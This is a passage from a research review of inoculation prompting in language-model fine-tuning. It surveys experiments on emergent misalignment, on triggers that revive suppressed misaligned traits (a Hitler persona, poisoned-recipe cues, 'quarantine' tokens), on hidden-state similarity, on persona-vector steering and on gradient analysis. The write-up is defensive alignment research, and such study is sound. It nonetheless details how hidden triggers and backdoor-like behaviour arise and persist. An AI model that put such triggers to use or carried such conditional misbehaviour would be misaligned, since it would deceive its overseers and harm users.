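Repeating the clean examples helped in itself, but a control that repeated them just as often with the request in the prompt did worse, so the prompts mattered too. Mistakes in sorting the data clearly increased the leakage when they put unwanted answers under ordinary prompts, but made little difference when they put clean answers under the request. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a few training prompts without the Spanish sentence accounted for about half of the total error.

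### Warnings inside the training text

Labelling bad behaviour in the training data may not be enough to keep a model from learning it, although inoculation might seem to imply that it is. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on insecure code surrounded by warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The table shows how often the model then produced vulnerable code on new requests.

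| Added to the ordinary clean code in training | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Vulnerable code without warnings | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the holes, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references, as in news or fiction | 23.3% |
| Extra examples of secure code | 10.0% |

The difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is not statistically significant. All the rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition. With a sample that small, the test could miss a moderate effect of the warnings, though they clearly didn't prevent the learning.

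Every output from the model trained with warnings also contained the warning. The warnings were evidently part of the text that the model learned to write, whereas an inoculation prompt is part of the input, which the training loss normally leaves out. A warning may well make vulnerable code less surprising, as a request for it does. But the model also learned to produce the warning, so the cue was still present at test time, and once the model had written "DO NOT USE", vulnerable code was the likely continuation.

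Enkhbayar's explanation is that the model represents warning about a vulnerability and writing one in much the same way. In a different model, Gemma 2 2B, an internal feature linked to code execution was about equally active with and without the warning, and far less active for safe code. This could help explain why the warning failed to act as a prohibition. A warning might still work as an inoculation prompt, which only has to predict the bad code. Moving the same warnings into the training prompts, and leaving them out at test time, would test this.

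## Irrelevant prompts, and triggers that remain after training

An inoculation prompt is a fixed piece of text added to every training example and removed after training. An irrelevant remark, such as one about Venus, can be used in the same way. If a model ties what it learns to whatever text was always present, training with the remark should also suppress an unwanted trait once the remark is removed, even though the remark does nothing to make that trait expected. This conditionalization would then account for part of inoculation's apparent success, and a prompt that resembled the training prompt could act as a *trigger*, a cue that brings the trait back.

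### Seven experiments with irrelevant prompts

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke repeated seven experiments from the two original inoculation papers with two new kinds of training prompt. The first kind was irrelevant, such as a fact about honey or the persona of a perfume designer, and did not make the model show the traits before training. The second kind requested the unwanted trait in several thousand different wordings. The table gives the team's own ratings of how strongly each experiment supports three claims.

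| Experiment | Irrelevant prompts weaken a trait | A fixed request weakens the wanted trait too | Rewording restores some of the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No, the opposite | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Gaming a scoring rule | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
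| Code that passes only the visible test | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Insulting replies on Reddit | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

The effect is clearest for the pairs of styles. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on about 10,000 answers that had both styles in a pair, and added a sentence to the start of each user message. Training with irrelevant sentences partly or completely suppressed some of the styles when the test used a different, neutral sentence, and completely suppressed both styles when the test had no added sentence. The suppression grew with the size of the dataset.

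In the Spanish experiment, by contrast, irrelevant sentences did not bring back English, and on general chat requests they made both Spanish and capitals more common. The opening section proposed this comparison to test whether any fixed string would work, and in this experiment the irrelevant ones did not. But the fixed request for Spanish suppressed the capitals as well as the Spanish, so it did more than account for the language of the answers.

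In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the effect varied between irrelevant prompts. When the training data was bad medical advice, a chess-player persona reduced broad misalignment but not the bad medical advice itself, and the team could not identify why. A commenter suggested that changing the prompt mainly affects the side effects of training, while the behaviour in the training answers survives better. Even switching between neutral prompts reduced misalignment. Models trained on insecure code under Qwen's default system prompt gave fewer misaligned answers when tested with "You are a helpful assistant." than models trained with that sentence.

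Rewording the request brought back most of the wanted traits, but in most experiments it brought back the unwanted ones too. With insecure code, rewording eliminated the reduction in broad misalignment. The one-layer model from the section on blocking gives a rough idea of why both traits return. Suppose three features can predict a trait: one present in every conversation, the meaning of the added sentence, and its exact wording. Their weights all start at zero, except that the meaning of the request already predicts the unwanted trait with a strength of 0.9. Training raises the weights of the features that are present by equal amounts until they sum to 1. The table shows what remains when the sentence is removed.

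| Training prompt | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One irrelevant sentence | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One request for the unwanted trait | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| The same request in thousands of wordings | 0.50 | 0.05 |

With thousands of wordings, no single wording occurs often enough to gain much strength, so its share goes to the other two features. Real rewordings also differ in how well they work as requests. If the average rewording started at 0.5 instead of 0.9, the unwanted trait would end at 0.25. Rewording can therefore bring a trait back by reducing conditionalization or by weakening the inoculation, and Riché and Warncke could not say how much each contributed. The toy model also does not fit the Spanish experiment, unless irrelevant sentences were a very weak cue there.

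A wanted trait may also be lost because the prompt requests everything in the training answers, leaving almost nothing to learn. Riché and Warncke think this may explain several of their results, including the one for insecure code. In that experiment, a prompt requesting insecure code worked as an inoculation, while one describing general misalignment did not. Writing insecure code was the wanted trait, so the prompt that worked had directly blocked it. In a variant of the medical experiment where the wanted trait was citing sources, inoculation made that trait more common, perhaps because misaligned answers cite fewer sources.

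These results come from a single training run per condition, on weaker models than some of the original experiments used. The measure of emergent misalignment also differed from the original, and the team could not reproduce the starting scores in two experiments. Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalization explains part of the effect in some cases, but that when inoculation works well, it mainly works as its inventors intended.

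### Cues that bring misalignment back

Dubiński and colleagues searched for triggers directly, mostly in models fine-tuned on answers from another source. One of their tests used the educational version of the insecure-code data, which had seemed harmless. The users' requests and their reasons for wanting insecure code vary, so the data has no single fixed prompt.

Across seven training runs on the educational data, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the same questions were placed inside a message about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The message alone did not cause this, because models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without it. GPT-4o, trained on the same educational data, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the educational message and 0.4% with a coding template.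 The original finding that educational data is safe therefore holds for GPT-4o but not for GPT-4.1, and the difference has not yet been explained.

GPT-4.1 still learned a trigger when the training prompts varied. The requests had a common purpose, and the test message also resembled their phrasing, so the result doesn't show whether meaning or wording set off the behaviour. It does show that training with prompts that explain the answer can leave a behaviour that depends on the prompt, even when those prompts share no fixed string.

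The same team then trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary insecure code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant." in every prompt. Restoring that sentence is an ambiguous test because it explicitly asks for malice. System prompts that ask for nothing bad, such as one describing a direct and honest assistant, are more informative. Several of these produced substantial misalignment in the inoculated models, but not in the original model or in a model trained on secure code. The inoculated models had learned to treat a short description of the assistant's character as a cue for misalignment, even when it described a good character.

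In a further experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from 90 harmless-looking personal answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model later gave his name as its own 31% of the time when the question used the same answer format as those 90 examples. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and set aside one that still showed the persona. The others almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly 100% of the time when given the training prompt again. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also triggered the persona at a substantial rate, as did prompts that shared only a few words with the original.

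The results varied widely between training runs. With one related prompt about roleplaying, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. The inoculation prompt also mattered. One prompt, about answering personal questions as a well-known twentieth-century person might have, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. It describes the training answers more closely than the roleplaying one, which may be why it left a narrower trigger, but two prompts are too few to establish this.

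Triggers also form without an inoculation prompt when only part of the training data is misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when asked about boredom on a fishing trip. The model learns this distinction from the recipes themselves, because fish perfectly predicts poison. Training on 10,000 ordinary chat examples *after* training on insecure code left a much weaker trigger. With a coding prompt, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without one.

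### Wording, meaning or internal state

An opposite instruction shares its subject and most of its words with the original, so it is hard to tell from such cases what a trigger depends on. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared similarity between texts with similarity between the model's hidden states. They inoculated Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, training some to give bad advice under the "malicious, evil" prompt and others to give capitalised answers in a foreign language under a prompt that asked for capitals. They then tested each model with 18 or 20 system prompts and measured how strongly each prompt brought back the suppressed behaviour.

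For the internal measure, they averaged the activations at the last prompt token over the inoculated training examples. They then scored each test prompt by the cosine similarity between its own activations at that token and this average. For comparison, a separate model scored how similar the test prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the strength of the returning behaviour.

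| Suppressed behaviour | Model | Internal similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The capitals example shows why text similarity can fail. An instruction not to write in uppercase is worded much like the training prompt. A request to write like a town crier is not, even though capitals would be natural in a town crier's announcement.

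The comparison somewhat favors the internal measure. Kwon and colleagues used the layer where its correlation was highest, which for capitals was at the end of the network. Activations there largely reflect what the model is about to write, so a high correlation is not surprising. Some of the test prompts also ask outright for bad advice, which a model can give without any harmful training. The results are correlational, as the team notes, and cover one model family. They do fit the cache experiments described earlier, in which much of what fine-tuning changed was in the template tokens just before the answer. If training attaches a trait to the model's state at those tokens, any prompt that produces a similar state becomes a trigger, whatever its wording.

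### Tying a trait to a new token

Researchers have tried to control what the trigger will be by inventing a token for it. A new token has no prior meaning and users cannot type it, so they should not be able to trigger a trait that depends on it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents about a "quarantine" token. According to these documents, AI systems may behave badly in contexts marked by the token but behave well elsewhere. After ordinary chat training, the model learned to give risky advice under system prompts that contained the token.

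Without the token, the model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained under the same prompts but without the documents or the new token. A meaningless tag in the prompt was therefore not enough to protect the comparison model. The first model's rate rose from 21% to 51% when the system prompt said in ordinary English that the assistant was in "quarantine mode", and to 38% and 43% with the words "sandbox" and "simulation". Before the training on risky advice, the rate was zero under all of these prompts. The documents had used ordinary words to explain the token, and those words became triggers too.

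The token's meaning explained only part of the effect. Documents in which the token made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or had no effect on it, still lowered harmful advice by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with about 32 for documents about unsafe behaviour. On broader tests of misalignment, the reductions were 13 and 20 points respectively. Some of the new behaviour seems to become tied to a context the model has learned to recognise, even if that context has no connection with harm.

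In a reinforcement-learning version, the prompts also contained formatting instructions, and the model was rewarded both for following them and for giving dangerous advice. Misalignment then came to depend partly on these instructions in the models with the new token, but hardly at all in models inoculated with a plain request. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the request already accounted for the behaviour, leaving little for the format to explain. If so, one potential trigger blocked another, much as the noise blocked the light in Kamin's experiment.

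Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, instead gave the token its meaning by freezing the model and training only the token's input and output vectors, using questions about roughly a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful examples with the token as the entire system prompt, alongside clean examples under other prompts, and deleted the token afterward. They used three open models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, with three training runs per condition.

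Their controls separate the effect of the token's meaning from the effect of its being impossible to type. One control token kept the vectors of the word "thing", and the English label, which directly requests the trait, was trained separately in a comparable way. The table averages results over two kinds of harmful advice and all three models. "Leakage" is how dangerous the answers were, from 0 to 1, when the prompt did not ask for danger. The last column is the share of answers to general questions that were misaligned when the prompt used the English label or a close variant.

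| Training label | Trained to stand for the trait | Leakage | Misaligned answers under the English label |
|---|---|---|---|
| English request | No | 0.126 | 17.9% |
| English request | Yes | 0.123 | 25.7% |
| New token | No | 0.152 | 2.0% |
| New token | Yes | 0.129 | 1.8% |

Extra training made the English request a stronger trigger but hardly changed leakage, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a stronger request always leaves less of the trait to learn. In Qwen, the extra training made over 70% of answers misaligned under the label before any harmful fine-tuning, yet the model still leaked about as much as it did without the extra training. The extra training used far more parameters than a single token has, so the two rows for English are not perfectly comparable with the two rows below them. Giving the new token a meaning reduced leakage, but the difference was clear in only three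 of the six combinations of task and model.

The two new tokens look equally safe in the last column because neither model had learned to associate the trait with the English label, but they differed on other prompts. In Qwen and Gemma, the ordinary word "thing" brought the trait back almost as strongly as the control token whose vectors were copied from it. A control token with random vectors did no better in Qwen, where a single letter was enough to bring the trait back. No such simple substitute for the trained token worked on the two kinds of advice.

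To find out why, Africa and Holmes compared the activations that the token produced with those from about 1,040 typed prompts, and none were similar. In Gemma and OLMo, typed prompts still produced similar activations after the token was trained, but the harmful fine-tuning then moved the token's activations away from theirs. The fine-tuning therefore helped create this separation as well as the association.

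Restoring the token's vectors brought the trait back, so the method had hidden it behind one input instead of preventing the model from learning it. A search that used the model's weights also found prompts that partly recovered the trait in Gemma and OLMo. The token gave little protection against sycophancy. Qwen agreed with users' wrong answers 27% of the time after this training, compared with 30% without inoculation and 18% with an English request. Its token was just as hard to reach with typed text, but the model had also become more agreeable under ordinary prompts, which hiding a trigger does not prevent.

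### Contrast in the data, and a cue outside the prompt

While the model with the quarantine token was learning to give risky advice, it saw no examples without the token to show which feature of the prompt mattered. Africa and Holmes supplied that contrast with their clean examples, following Dymkiewicz and colleagues, who had tested how much the prompts on such examples matter. Giving all the clean examples the same helpful-assistant prompt reduced leakage of the unwanted trait on average, but increased it for a poetic writing style. Varying those prompts reduced leakage further. Clean examples also have to show the wanted trait. When the team used neutral answers that were neither in French nor in capitals, the model suppressed the capitals but hardly spoke French by default.

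Replacing up to half of the unwanted answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones also lowered the trait under that prompt after training, roughly in proportion, so the model learned approximately how often the trait followed the prompt. In another version, unwanted answers appeared only when the prompt contained both the request and a designated password, while requests with a wrong password got clean answers. After training, the trait was much weaker with the password or the request alone than with both. Gradient descent can evidently tie a behaviour to a precise condition if some training examples cover cases where the condition fails.

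Inoculation adapters take the cue out of the prompt altogether. Riché and colleagues tested for surprising triggers in three of their experiments, using prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, reused its key words in a harmless sense, or mentioned the subject of the training data. All four kinds brought the unwanted trait back after ordinary inoculation, but none raised it above the original model's level after training with a frozen adapter. An automated search through 20 long conversations per model also found no new triggers, although no search can rule them out.

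Two variants let the model adjust the adapter's strength for each input during training. These preserved more of the wanted trait, but some triggers reappeared, more of them in the more flexible variant. The plain adapter preserved less of the wanted trait than prompting did. Uncertainty was large across all nine experiments, so it's unclear how much better the adapters are overall.

An adapter might still act as a trigger that no user can supply. In several experiments, an adapter for an unrelated trait lowered both the wanted and the unwanted trait, as an irrelevant prompt often does. Riché and colleagues suspect conditionalization there too. Reattaching the adapter to the trained model, and attaching it to the original model for comparison, would help to settle whether they are right.

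### A stronger pathway or a new trigger

The same comparison is necessary for prompts. Let $B_0(q)$ be how often the original model shows a behaviour under prompt $q$, and $B_1(q)$ how often the trained model does. The part of the change that depends on the prompt is

$$C(q) = \big[B_1(q) - B_0(q)\big] - \big[B_1(\text{ordinary}) - B_0(\text{ordinary})\big]$$

Harmful advice rose from 0 to 51% under the "quarantine mode" prompt and from 0 to 21% under the ordinary prompt, so $C$ is 30 percentage points. The original model showed no harmful behaviour under the "quarantine mode" prompt, so this is a new trigger. In Kwon and colleagues' smaller model, the "malicious, evil" prompt raised misalignment after inoculation from 1.2% to 48.1%, but part of that increase is the original model's response to a request for malice. Only an increase beyond that response would show that training had strengthened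 the pathway.

If a behaviour is missing after training with an irrelevant remark in the prompt, the remark or something similar has most likely become a trigger, because the model had to learn the whole behaviour. After training with a request for the behaviour, a low rate of it is weaker evidence of a new trigger.

In the Spanish experiment, the loss of capitals suggests that a working request for Spanish also became a new trigger for capitals. One could identify the trigger by asking the trained model for Spanish in new words, on a subject unrelated to maths. If the answer contained capitals, that would mean requests for Spanish in general trigger them. If capitals returned only with the original sentence, the trigger would be its wording.

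## Measuring how a prompt changes the gradient

One explanation of inoculation is that a request in the training prompt leaves the model less to learn. If so, the effect should be measurable before training begins, but most of the evidence comes from how models behave after training. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) instead measured the loss and the gradient at the start of training, with and without the request in the prompt, in *Shifting the Gradient*.

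The training data were 4,681 "evil" answers that Qwen2.5-7B had written under prompts asking for malice. The answers included advice to isolate people from anyone who might disagree with them. Fine-tuning the same model on these answers, without those prompts, raised its evil score from 0 to 91.7 out of 100, as rated by a judge model.

### Persona vectors and preventative steering

A *persona vector* is a steering vector for a character trait. To compute one for evil, researchers ask the model the same questions under two system prompts, one that begins "You are an evil assistant." and one that says "You are a helpful assistant." They keep a question if the judge rates the first answer at least 50 for evil and the second below 50. For each layer, they average the activations over the tokens of the evil answers and subtract the average for the helpful ones.

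Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced this method in 2025, also proposed using the vector during training, which they called *preventative steering*. The developer replaces the activations $h$ at one layer with

$$\tilde h = h + \epsilon v$$

where $v$ is the persona vector and $\epsilon$ sets its strength, and stops adding the vector once training ends. Grant and colleagues added it at every token after the 20th of the model's 28 layers, with a strength of 2.

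Like an inoculation prompt, the vector makes the model more evil during training and is absent afterwards. Steering reduced the final evil score from 91.7 to 33.3. Inoculation, which put one of three randomly chosen requests for malice at the start of each user message, reduced it to 31.6. The team could have made both methods stronger, but chose settings at which the model still learned about half of a harmless habit, writing in capitals, when trained on a capitalised version of the same data.

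### The direction and size of the error

The gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at a token indicates how the loss would respond if those activations changed. Its negative is the direction that would lower the loss fastest. Grant and colleagues compared this direction with the persona vector:

$$C_t = \cos\!\left(-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t},\, v\right)$$

A positive value means the training answer pushes the activations towards evil, and a negative value means it pushes them away. The table gives averages at layer 20 before any training on the evil data, and the average loss per token.

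| Added to the model's input or activations | Cosine with the evil direction | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0122 | 3.703 |
| Requests for evil | 0.0023 | 3.358 |
| Neutral instructions | 0.0145 | 3.831 |
| Evil steering vector | −0.0214 | 3.968 |

These cosines are small, but two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.017, positive or negative. Averaging over many tokens cancels chance values of that size, and the average along a random direction was close to zero.

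The requests removed about four fifths of the push towards evil. They also lowered the loss, as the explanation requires, while neutral instructions did neither. But the loss fell by only 9%, far less than the evil score fell after training. This is probably because the loss is averaged over every token of the answer, including the many ordinary words that a request for evil does not help to predict. Grant and colleagues leave measuring the loss on the evil tokens alone to future work.

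A cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so it doesn't measure how large the remaining error is. The loss roughly measures the error's size but not its direction. Neither measures how much the update will affect prompts without the request, which depends on the kernel $K$.

### How the loss and the gradient are linked

Steering raised the loss, so it can't protect the model by making the answers easier to predict. The link between the two measurements explains what it does instead. Changing $\epsilon$ shifts the activations at every token along $v$, so by the chain rule

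$$\frac{dL}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}\right)^{\!\top} v$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the total push along the persona vector. As long as the answers push towards evil, adding more of the vector lowers the loss. The loss is lowest where the push is zero, and beyond that point the push reverses and the loss rises.

The loss was lowest at a steering strength of 0.75, and the average cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. If the loss followed a parabola with its minimum at 0.75, the push at a strength of 2 would be about 1.7 times as strong as with no steering, and in the opposite direction. The measured cosines at those two strengths have a ratio of about 1.75. The agreement is partly luck, since cosines leave out the gradient's length, but it fits the idea that the vector supplies more evil than the answers contain and that training compensates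 for the excess.

The compensation remains after the steering vector is removed. After training with steering, the model's activations were 7.0 units further from evil along the persona vector than the original model's. They were 5.7 units closer to evil than the original model's after ordinary training and 2.2 units closer after inoculation.

When the measurement was repeated with the requests in the prompt, the strength with the lowest loss fell from 0.75 to 0.25. This is the clearest evidence of explaining away, because it means that along this direction the requests had already supplied about two thirds of the shift that best fit the answers.

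This also explains why inoculation is poor at removing a trait the model already has. When Grant and colleagues continued training an evil model on more evil answers, steering lowered its final score by 61.0 points compared with continued ordinary training. The three requests lowered it by only 0.7. A request can remove the reason to become more evil, but it creates little pressure to become less so. (A single fixed request did slightly better on a less evil model, with an average reduction of 4.8 points.)

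However, requests for evil and steering vectors change the gradient differently. The team measured the average shift that the requests caused in each layer's activations, then trained with these shifts in place of the requests. This protected the model well, with a final score of 13.0. But the resulting gradient was less similar to the gradient under the requests (average cosine 0.43) than the gradient with no protection was (0.67). Adding the full shift at every layer may have made the total shift too large, since shifts in early layers carry through to later ones.

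### Forcing and deleting the push

To test whether the push towards evil causes the trait, the team altered the gradient at every layer and token during training. They made its component along the evil direction point away from evil, made it point towards evil, or removed it. The table gives evil scores after one pass through the data, so they are not comparable with scores from the main runs, which made three passes.

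| Protection | Gradient unaltered | Forced away from evil | Forced towards evil | Component deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Steering vector | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Requests for evil | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

Forcing the sign of the component changed what the model learned. Forcing it towards evil produced a score of 97.7 even when the training answers were harmless. Doing the same along a random direction had almost no effect on an unprotected model. But forcing the component towards evil also reduced the coherence of the unprotected model's answers from 89 to 31 out of 100, and forcing it away for three passes left the model unable to write sensible text.

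The requests used in inoculation must protect the model largely by changing the gradient in directions other than the evil direction. If they worked by cancelling the push that evil answers give the activations along that direction, deleting the push should work as well as a request. But an unprotected model became just as evil with the push deleted, and deleting it under inoculation did not weaken the protection. Steering depends more on the evil direction, since the deletion weakened its protection without removing it. Even for steering, the evil direction accounts for at most about 8% of the squared change in the gradient.

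It may seem odd that forcing the component matters so much when deleting it matters so little. Forcing makes every token push the same way, whereas in ordinary training the tokens' pushes partly cancel. Deleting a component of the activation gradient also doesn't stop the activations from moving in that direction, because training changes weights and not activations. Grant and colleagues derive the approximate change after one step:

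$$\Delta h_t \approx -\eta \sum_{t'} J_t J_{t'}^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{t'}}$$

Here $J_t$ contains the derivatives of the activations at token $t$ with respect to the weights. The products $J_t J_{t'}^\top$ couple different activation directions and different tokens, as the kernel couples scores. An activation gradient with no component along the evil direction can therefore still move the activations along it.

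### The number of requests

The first-step measurements are poor predictors of how well inoculation works. Grant and colleagues repeated them on three other models, with different numbers of requests to choose from. Without inoculation, all four models ended with evil scores between 90 and 93.

| Model | Requests | Cosine without requests | Cosine with requests | Change in loss | Evil score after training |
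|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0.0186 | 0.0069 | −0.08 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.0034 | −0.0063 | −0.14 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 0.0122 | 0.0023 | −0.35 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 0.0112 | 0.0022 | −0.63 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 0.0112 | 0.0009 | −0.68 | 0.9 |

The two rows for Qwen2.5-14B have almost the same cosine and loss, but one model ended up very evil and the other hardly evil at all. Across the table, the number of requests predicts the outcome far better than either cosine or loss. In Qwen2.5-7B, the final score was 1.7 with one request, 31.6 with three and 75.7 with ten.

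Sycophancy showed the same pattern. Nine single requests left an average score of 5.6, while sets of three and five left 41.1 and 79.5. Among the nine, those that shifted the gradient more tended to protect better (a rank correlation of 0.65, just short of statistical significance). Wichers and colleagues found a similar link between elicitation strength and protection. The sets protected much less than single requests, even though their gradient readings were in the same range.

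If the first step is nearly the same for one request as for ten, the difference has to build up over many steps. With a single request, every step can strengthen the link between the same words and the evil answers, while ten requests divide the steps among them, much as the rewordings do in Riché and Warncke's experiments. A smaller prediction error therefore doesn't fully explain why a single request works so well. Part of its effect seems to come from concentrating the remaining update on the same words.

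Protection also weakened during training. In runs on capitalised evil answers, the model trained with three requests had 9% of the unprotected model's evil score after one pass and 35% after three passes. The softmax calculation in the section on blocking predicts this kind of gradual loss.

### Irrelevant prompts and a changed system prompt

To test for conditionalization, Grant and colleagues trained models with a single random fact, such as the speed of light, or a single neutral instruction. Models given random facts kept 97% of the unprotected model's evil score, and those given neutral instructions kept 95%. Models given a single request for sycophancy kept 66% on average, but their final scores ranged from 12.1 to 84.0. The team also varied the length of training, the number of prompts and the tokens included in the loss, and every random or neutral prompt still left at least 92% of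 the trait.

This seems to contradict the experiments in which irrelevant prompts suppressed traits. One difference is how much of the training context remained during testing. In their main experiments, Grant and colleagues used the system prompt "You are an LLM chatbot." in both training and testing, and removed only the added sentence for the test. When they tested with Qwen's default system prompt, the inoculated model's evil score fell from 31.6 to 1.2, and the steered model's from 33.3 to 4.8. Scores for models trained with requests for sycophancy fell by 51.1 points on average. Much of the trait that survived these methods was evidently tied to the system prompt.

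The unprotected model lost only 6.7 points, though, so a constant system prompt does not by itself make a trait conditional. The change of system prompt only partly reconciles the two sets of results. A partly learned trait may need more of the training context to appear than a fully learned one. The kind of trait may also matter, since Riché and Warncke saw the strongest suppression for pairs of writing styles and none in the Spanish experiment.

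### The Spanish request again

A single fixed prompt that described one habit in the answers could also suppress another that it did not describe. When the answers were both evil and capitalised, a single request for evil left only 2% of the capitals, and a single request for capitals left only 18% of the evil score. The effect was weaker with sets of three requests. Requests for evil then left 51% of the capitals, and requests for capitals left 80% of the evil score. Even a prompt that described nothing in the answers sometimes had an effect. One request for sycophancy left only 55% of the evil score and 53% of the capitals, although another left 92% of the evil score.

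The team also repeated the Spanish experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, with "You always speak in Spanish." in the system prompt. The table shows how much Spanish and how many capitals remained when they removed the sentence. Without the sentence in training, both values were at least 97.

| Training answers | Training recipe | Spanish score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated into Spanish | Grant and colleagues', loss on all tokens | 0.0 | 35% |
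| Translated into Spanish | The same, loss on the answer only | 0.0 | 92% |
| Translated into Spanish | Tan and colleagues' | 0.0 | 98% |
| The model's own Spanish | Grant and colleagues', loss on all tokens | 1.1 | 3% |
| The model's own Spanish | Tan and colleagues' | 0.8 | 58% |

The request always suppressed Spanish, but the capitals were almost absent in some runs and almost fully learned in others. An irrelevant fact in the same place suppressed neither habit. By the test in the opening section, the request acted only as a request in some runs, while in others everything else in the answers also came to depend on it.

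Computing the loss on all tokens also trains the model to write the request. This may make the request a more distinctive cue, but nobody has tested this explanation. The loss setting matters less in other cases, such as the evil answers, which the model had also written itself. There, a single request suppressed nearly all the capitals with either setting.

In an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues, a request for capitals left the model speaking Spanish almost perfectly. Grant and colleagues used the same recipe but found that the request reduced the Spanish score from 99.3 to 21.5. They could not resolve the discrepancy.

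### A formal account of explaining away

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, put the idea of explaining away into mathematical form in June 2026. They start from training that maximises a reward $r$ while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to its original probabilities $p_0$. The best possible model is then

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

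A reward usually favours several things at once, such as Spanish and capitals. They treat it as a product of scores $c_i$, one for how well the answer expresses each concept, which becomes a sum after taking logarithms:

$$\log p^*(y \mid x) = \log p_0(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + \text{constant}$$

Now suppose that a prompt $s$ requests one of the concepts. The request changes the log-probability of an answer by

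$$A(y) = \log p_0(y \mid x, s) - \log p_0(y \mid x)$$

Let $q$ be the distribution of the training answers. Without the request, training has to change the log-probabilities by $\log q - \log p_0(y \mid x)$. With it, the necessary change is

$$\log q(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y \mid x, s) = \big[\log q(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y \mid x)\big] - A(y)$$

If $A$ matches the requested concept's term in the sum, that term cancels and the other concepts remain to be learned.

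A calculation with invented numbers shows how closely the prompted model's behavior has to match the training data. Suppose the original model answers in Spanish 2% of the time on ordinary prompts and 95% of the time when the prompt requests Spanish. Training with the request multiplies the odds of Spanish by whatever factor is needed to match the data, and the same factor applies to ordinary prompts.

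| Spanish among the training answers | Spanish on ordinary prompts, trained without the request | Spanish on ordinary prompts, trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 2% |
| 99% | 99% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 52% |

Going from 95% to 99.9% adds only 4.9 percentage points but multiplies the odds by 53. For the last row, Wichers and colleagues' formula, which adds changes in a trait's score, would give only 7% if the whole change carried over. Developers usually stop training long before the model matches the data this closely, but the calculation gives another reason to expect inoculation to weaken as training continues.

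Three assumptions carry the argument:

- The request has to raise the probability of the same answers that the unwanted part of the reward favours, and by about the same amount.
- The concepts have to be independent, so that supplying one leaves the others unchanged.
- The remaining change has to carry over to prompts without the request.

The equations only describe the model while the request is present, so they don't guarantee that what it learns will carry over to prompts without it. They would fit equally well if the model tied every habit to the request and otherwise answered as before. This seems to have happened with Grant and colleagues' request for capitals. That request gave the model no obvious reason to expect malice, so training should still have taught it malice, yet most of the malice was missing from its answers when the request was absent.

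### Testing it on five planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues tested the framework on Llama 3.1 8B by planting five traits in its training data, one at a time. The traits were mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, avoiding conflict, formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote about 5% of the supervised training answers to show it. They also generated new pairs for about 5% of the preference pairs used in the later DPO stage, with the trait in the preferred answer but not in the other. After training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to one set of test questions.

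They then repeated the DPO stage with four ways of removing the trait from the training signal. One was an inoculation prompt, added only to the preferred answers. The others were steering the model, subtracting a score for the trait from the reward, and leaving trait-related words out of training. All four reduced the planted traits, by amounts that varied with the trait and method. Leaving out words worked less well for broad traits such as formality, which are hard to locate in particular words.

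This supports the prediction that supplying a concept by different means has similar effects. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the test did not compare the inoculation prompts with irrelevant ones, so it cannot rule out conditionalization.

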